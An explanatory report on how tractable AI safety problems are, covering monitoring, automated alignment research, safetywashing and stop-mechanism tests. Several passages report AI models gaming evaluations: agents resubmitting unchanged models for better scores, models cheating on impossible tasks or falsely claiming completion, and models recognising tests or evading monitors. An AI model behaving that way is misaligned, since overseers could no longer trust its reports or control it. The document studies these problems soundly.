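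Gekker and colleagues asked about provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying itself off its servers. That is much narrower than verifying AI systems in general, and closer to what engineers can already prove about the software around a model. Their findings therefore don't mean that experts became more optimistic about formal proof between 2025 and 2026.

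Commercial interests may also have influenced the newer ranking. Specifications for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and helped design the study. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, the research institute where several of them work, had independent reviewers look for bias. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* says that many of the most important areas are also among the hardest to carry out.

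### How long will present methods last?

O'Brien and colleagues asked about progress within two years. Suppose a method for detecting tampering would take two years to develop and would fail on models released a year after that. A researcher who expects those models in 2030 would consider it a good investment, while one who expects them next year would consider it a waste of money. They could agree on everything about the method and still rate its tractability differently.

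Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI take the pessimistic view in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They point out that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than people. Such models are often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that rely on these signs may fail on more capable models.

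Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. The title of a 2025 Google DeepMind paper states that language models struggle to evade monitors when they need their chain of thought. That may still be true, but GPT-6 Astra needs its chain of thought for fewer tasks than its predecessor did.

The best reply is that some methods will stay effective longer than others as models change. Ending a process works as well on a clever model as on a simple one, provided the model can't get around the control software. For methods that depend on the model's behaviour, researchers could settle much of the dispute by repeating one measurement on each new model, as *EvalDetectBench* did for models' ability to recognise tests. The trend would at least show how fast a method is becoming less effective, though a sudden change in model design could break the trend.

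### Does partial evidence help or mislead?

Any decision to use an agent relies on incomplete evidence. Many researchers think some evidence is better than none. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a large body of evidence can persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if each study is correct, because the studies may share a mistaken assumption.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its agent would tamper with its stop mechanism. The bank runs ten kinds of test. A safe agent always passes, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that the agent is unsafe to about 0.1 percent.

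But all ten tests run in the same simulator. If there is a 10 percent chance that an unsafe agent can recognise the simulator and pass everything, the probability of ten passes from an unsafe agent is

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the agent is unsafe is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9 percent.

This is about 90 times the first answer. Running another hundred tests in the same simulator would barely reduce it. The bank would do better to run one test in a different environment.

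Anthropic has described a real case of false reassurance. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it says its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

People who favour partial evidence can also cite this case, because the failure led to a better test. Their argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, as in aviation simulators or ordinary software. For example, if the bank's agent takes seven seconds to stop during a trial with small payments, the engineers can repair it before raising the limit. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research lacks such feedback for the worst failures, because the first visible mistake may be a catastrophe. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to failures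 of very different severity.

A respondent to a survey by O'Brien and colleagues raised the related concern that researchers may be able to detect dangerous abilities they already suspect, but have much more trouble detecting ones they haven't thought of. Partial evidence is therefore less misleading when a report names the failures researchers tested for.

### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI agents could do safety research, human researchers' time would no longer limit its pace, and every estimate of how tractable its problems are would have to rise. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models can speed up safety research as they already speed up the development of their successors. An August study gives the most detailed answer so far.

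Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its scores and tried again. Agents could read one another's results but not the test questions.

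On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, would close half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one score and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

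The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark they had never been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The 28 human researchers each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and were given up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

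The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents learned from about 150 attempts per behaviour. Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the agents' score. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring one would still look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods work.

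In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated behavioural audit, close to the released version's 72 percent. This is encouraging because developers will need weaker models to help align stronger ones. But both scores cover only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

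Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the true number of cheating attempts may be higher, because the agents were copies of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 also reviewed their code and confirmed the suspected cases.

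Bowkis and colleagues had already distinguished this kind of work from the kind they worry about. Improving a benchmark score has a clear measure of success. Deciding whether the score is evidence about a future model is much harder, and people often judge such questions badly. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers may therefore leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. An agent might also make mistakes that no person would look for, such as putting "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can read.

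Current models already give some reason for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples.

The August study doesn't refute this argument, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For controllability, automation should help most where a good test already exists. An automated researcher could probably use a benchmark like *ShutdownMod* to train a model that obeys stop commands more often. The developer would then need a different benchmark to show the training worked. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an agent would secretly disable its stop mechanism, so an automated researcher would have no reliable score to improve.

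The argument against automation is also limited, because human researchers share assumptions and overlook errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They propose giving agents completed research projects that have known answers and that the agents haven't seen, then measuring how often the agents reach the right conclusion. Such experiments could settle much of this dispute within a few years, at least for problems that people have already solved.

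### Does safety research mainly advance capabilities?

Some researchers suspect that some apparent progress in safety is just a result of better models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety. If they are right, some research areas look tractable only because scores in those areas rise whenever companies train larger models.

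They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, using the single combination of twelve ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For five models ranked identically except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

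MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well they match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena had a 62.1 percent correlation. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two supposed measures of alignment were about as closely related to capability as other capability tests are. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

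Defenders of alignment research usually argue that what a system can do differs from how readily people can direct it. Ren and colleagues reply that the popular benchmarks of 2024 didn't capture this difference. Their result is weaker evidence against newer research. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared each model with itself before and after brief training, so model size can't explain the improvement. Some problems also get worse as models improve. Newer closed models more often recognise that they are being tested, so more capable models would probably score worse on a benchmark that penalised this.

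A correlation between test scores and capability also matters less to a standards committee than to a funder. The funder wants to know what a research grant achieved, while a bank using the agent only needs it to stop, whether because of safety research or because the agent understands instructions better. The committee should still ask for the correlation, since a test that mostly measures capability may give a high score to a very capable agent that is also good at avoiding control.

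### Is the bottleneck science or incentives?

Casper and Mindermann blame many recent incidents on weak incentives rather than missing methods. Gekker and colleagues similarly list distribution, integration, cost and organisational capacity as reasons companies don't adopt existing fixes.

Researchers name different bottlenecks. Five of the experts who favoured research on dangerous capabilities told O'Brien and colleagues that the main bottleneck was a lack of money for talented people. Chen and colleagues blame the time human researchers need to run an experiment and check the result. Bowkis and colleagues say the obstacle is that nobody knows how to judge certain kinds of research reliably. These explanations can all be true of different problems. For example, more money would help a laboratory run more timed tests of halting an AI system, but it wouldn't by itself produce a valid test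 for secret tampering.

Incentives also influence what researchers study. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research aimed at understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, which includes much of the theory about whether an agent would accept being shut down, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The shift followed the arrival of commercial chat models, which gave companies immediate problems to solve.

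These figures are shares of the field's papers, and the total can change. If the total had grown tenfold, the number of papers on understanding models would have grown almost sixfold despite their smaller share, but the number on agent foundations would still have fallen by about two thirds. The low ratings for theory in O'Brien and colleagues' survey may therefore partly reflect how few people now work on theory.

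A natural experiment could show how much incentives matter. If one country required developers to meet a stopping time and another didn't, researchers could compare how quickly companies in each place met it. If companies complied quickly without any new method, that would suggest incentives had been the obstacle.

### How three organisations direct their effort

Developers and public institutes also reveal their priorities by what they work on. Lists of papers show this only roughly, because they leave out unpublished work and don't show how many people or chips each project used. Company accounts may not help either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 as £1.3 billion, but that figure covers the whole company and leaves out most of its costs, such as computing for Gemini. Any percentages for how each organisation divides its effort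 would therefore be guesswork.

The papers still differ somewhat in emphasis. In 2025, Google DeepMind published work on many approaches, including tests for stealth, monitoring of chains of thought and new training methods. One of its interpretability teams also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, and made the technique a lower priority. This is unusually clear evidence that an organisation changed its estimate of what is tractable.

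Anthropic has published several studies on automating research. Its *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that did better than people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and suggests that automating this kind of research is "already practical". Other papers on the blog cover red-teaming and how teams of agents behave.

AISI tests other organisations' models, such as Mythos 5. Bowkis and colleagues want more research on scalable oversight and on how training generalises, but that is their own proposal, not AISI's agenda. O'Brien and colleagues report that AISI staff have also endorsed AI control, which is research on keeping systems safe even if they try to escape oversight. Google DeepMind has endorsed it too.

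Anthropic may be optimistic and Bowkis and colleagues cautious partly because their organisations have different roles. A developer can try hundreds of training methods and keep whichever works, while staff at a government institute have to ask what would happen if a developer's conclusion were wrong. This is a reason to look for researchers who disagree with their own organisation's usual position, though it doesn't make either view mistaken.

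### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

Measurements could show how quickly methods stop working, how often automated researchers make undetected mistakes, and whether a benchmark merely tracks capability, but they can't show how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose everyone agrees that the bank sends its agent 200 stop commands a year, that the agent ignores one in a thousand, and that each failure costs £50,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. If the agent saves the bank £100,000 a year, its directors may be happy to use it. A small supplier that could go bankrupt over one missing payment may object, even though it accepts every figure. More testing wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but a promise by the bank to cover the supplier's losses might.

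*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar division among 272 experts. They disagreed about whether companies that supply AI infrastructure should be responsible for harm caused by interacting agents. The study describes this disagreement as largely normative, since it depends on how much blame people assign to distant causes. Disagreements about misalignment and dangerous capabilities were partly factual, but there were no historical rates to check the estimates against. The experts weren't asked how tractable each risk was.

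Many arguments about what can be solved soon combine a disagreement about how well a method works with a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who says that monitoring is "good enough" may think it catches a lot, or may be willing to accept more failures. Asking what share of tampering attempts they expect a monitor to catch can separate the two. If one expert expects 99 percent and another expects 80 percent, they can plan an experiment. If both expect 95 percent and only one would release the agent, they need a decision about acceptable risk.

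When no experiment is possible yet, somebody has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A committee could require a bank to show that its AI agent is safe before using it, or require a regulator to show that the agent is dangerous before restricting it.
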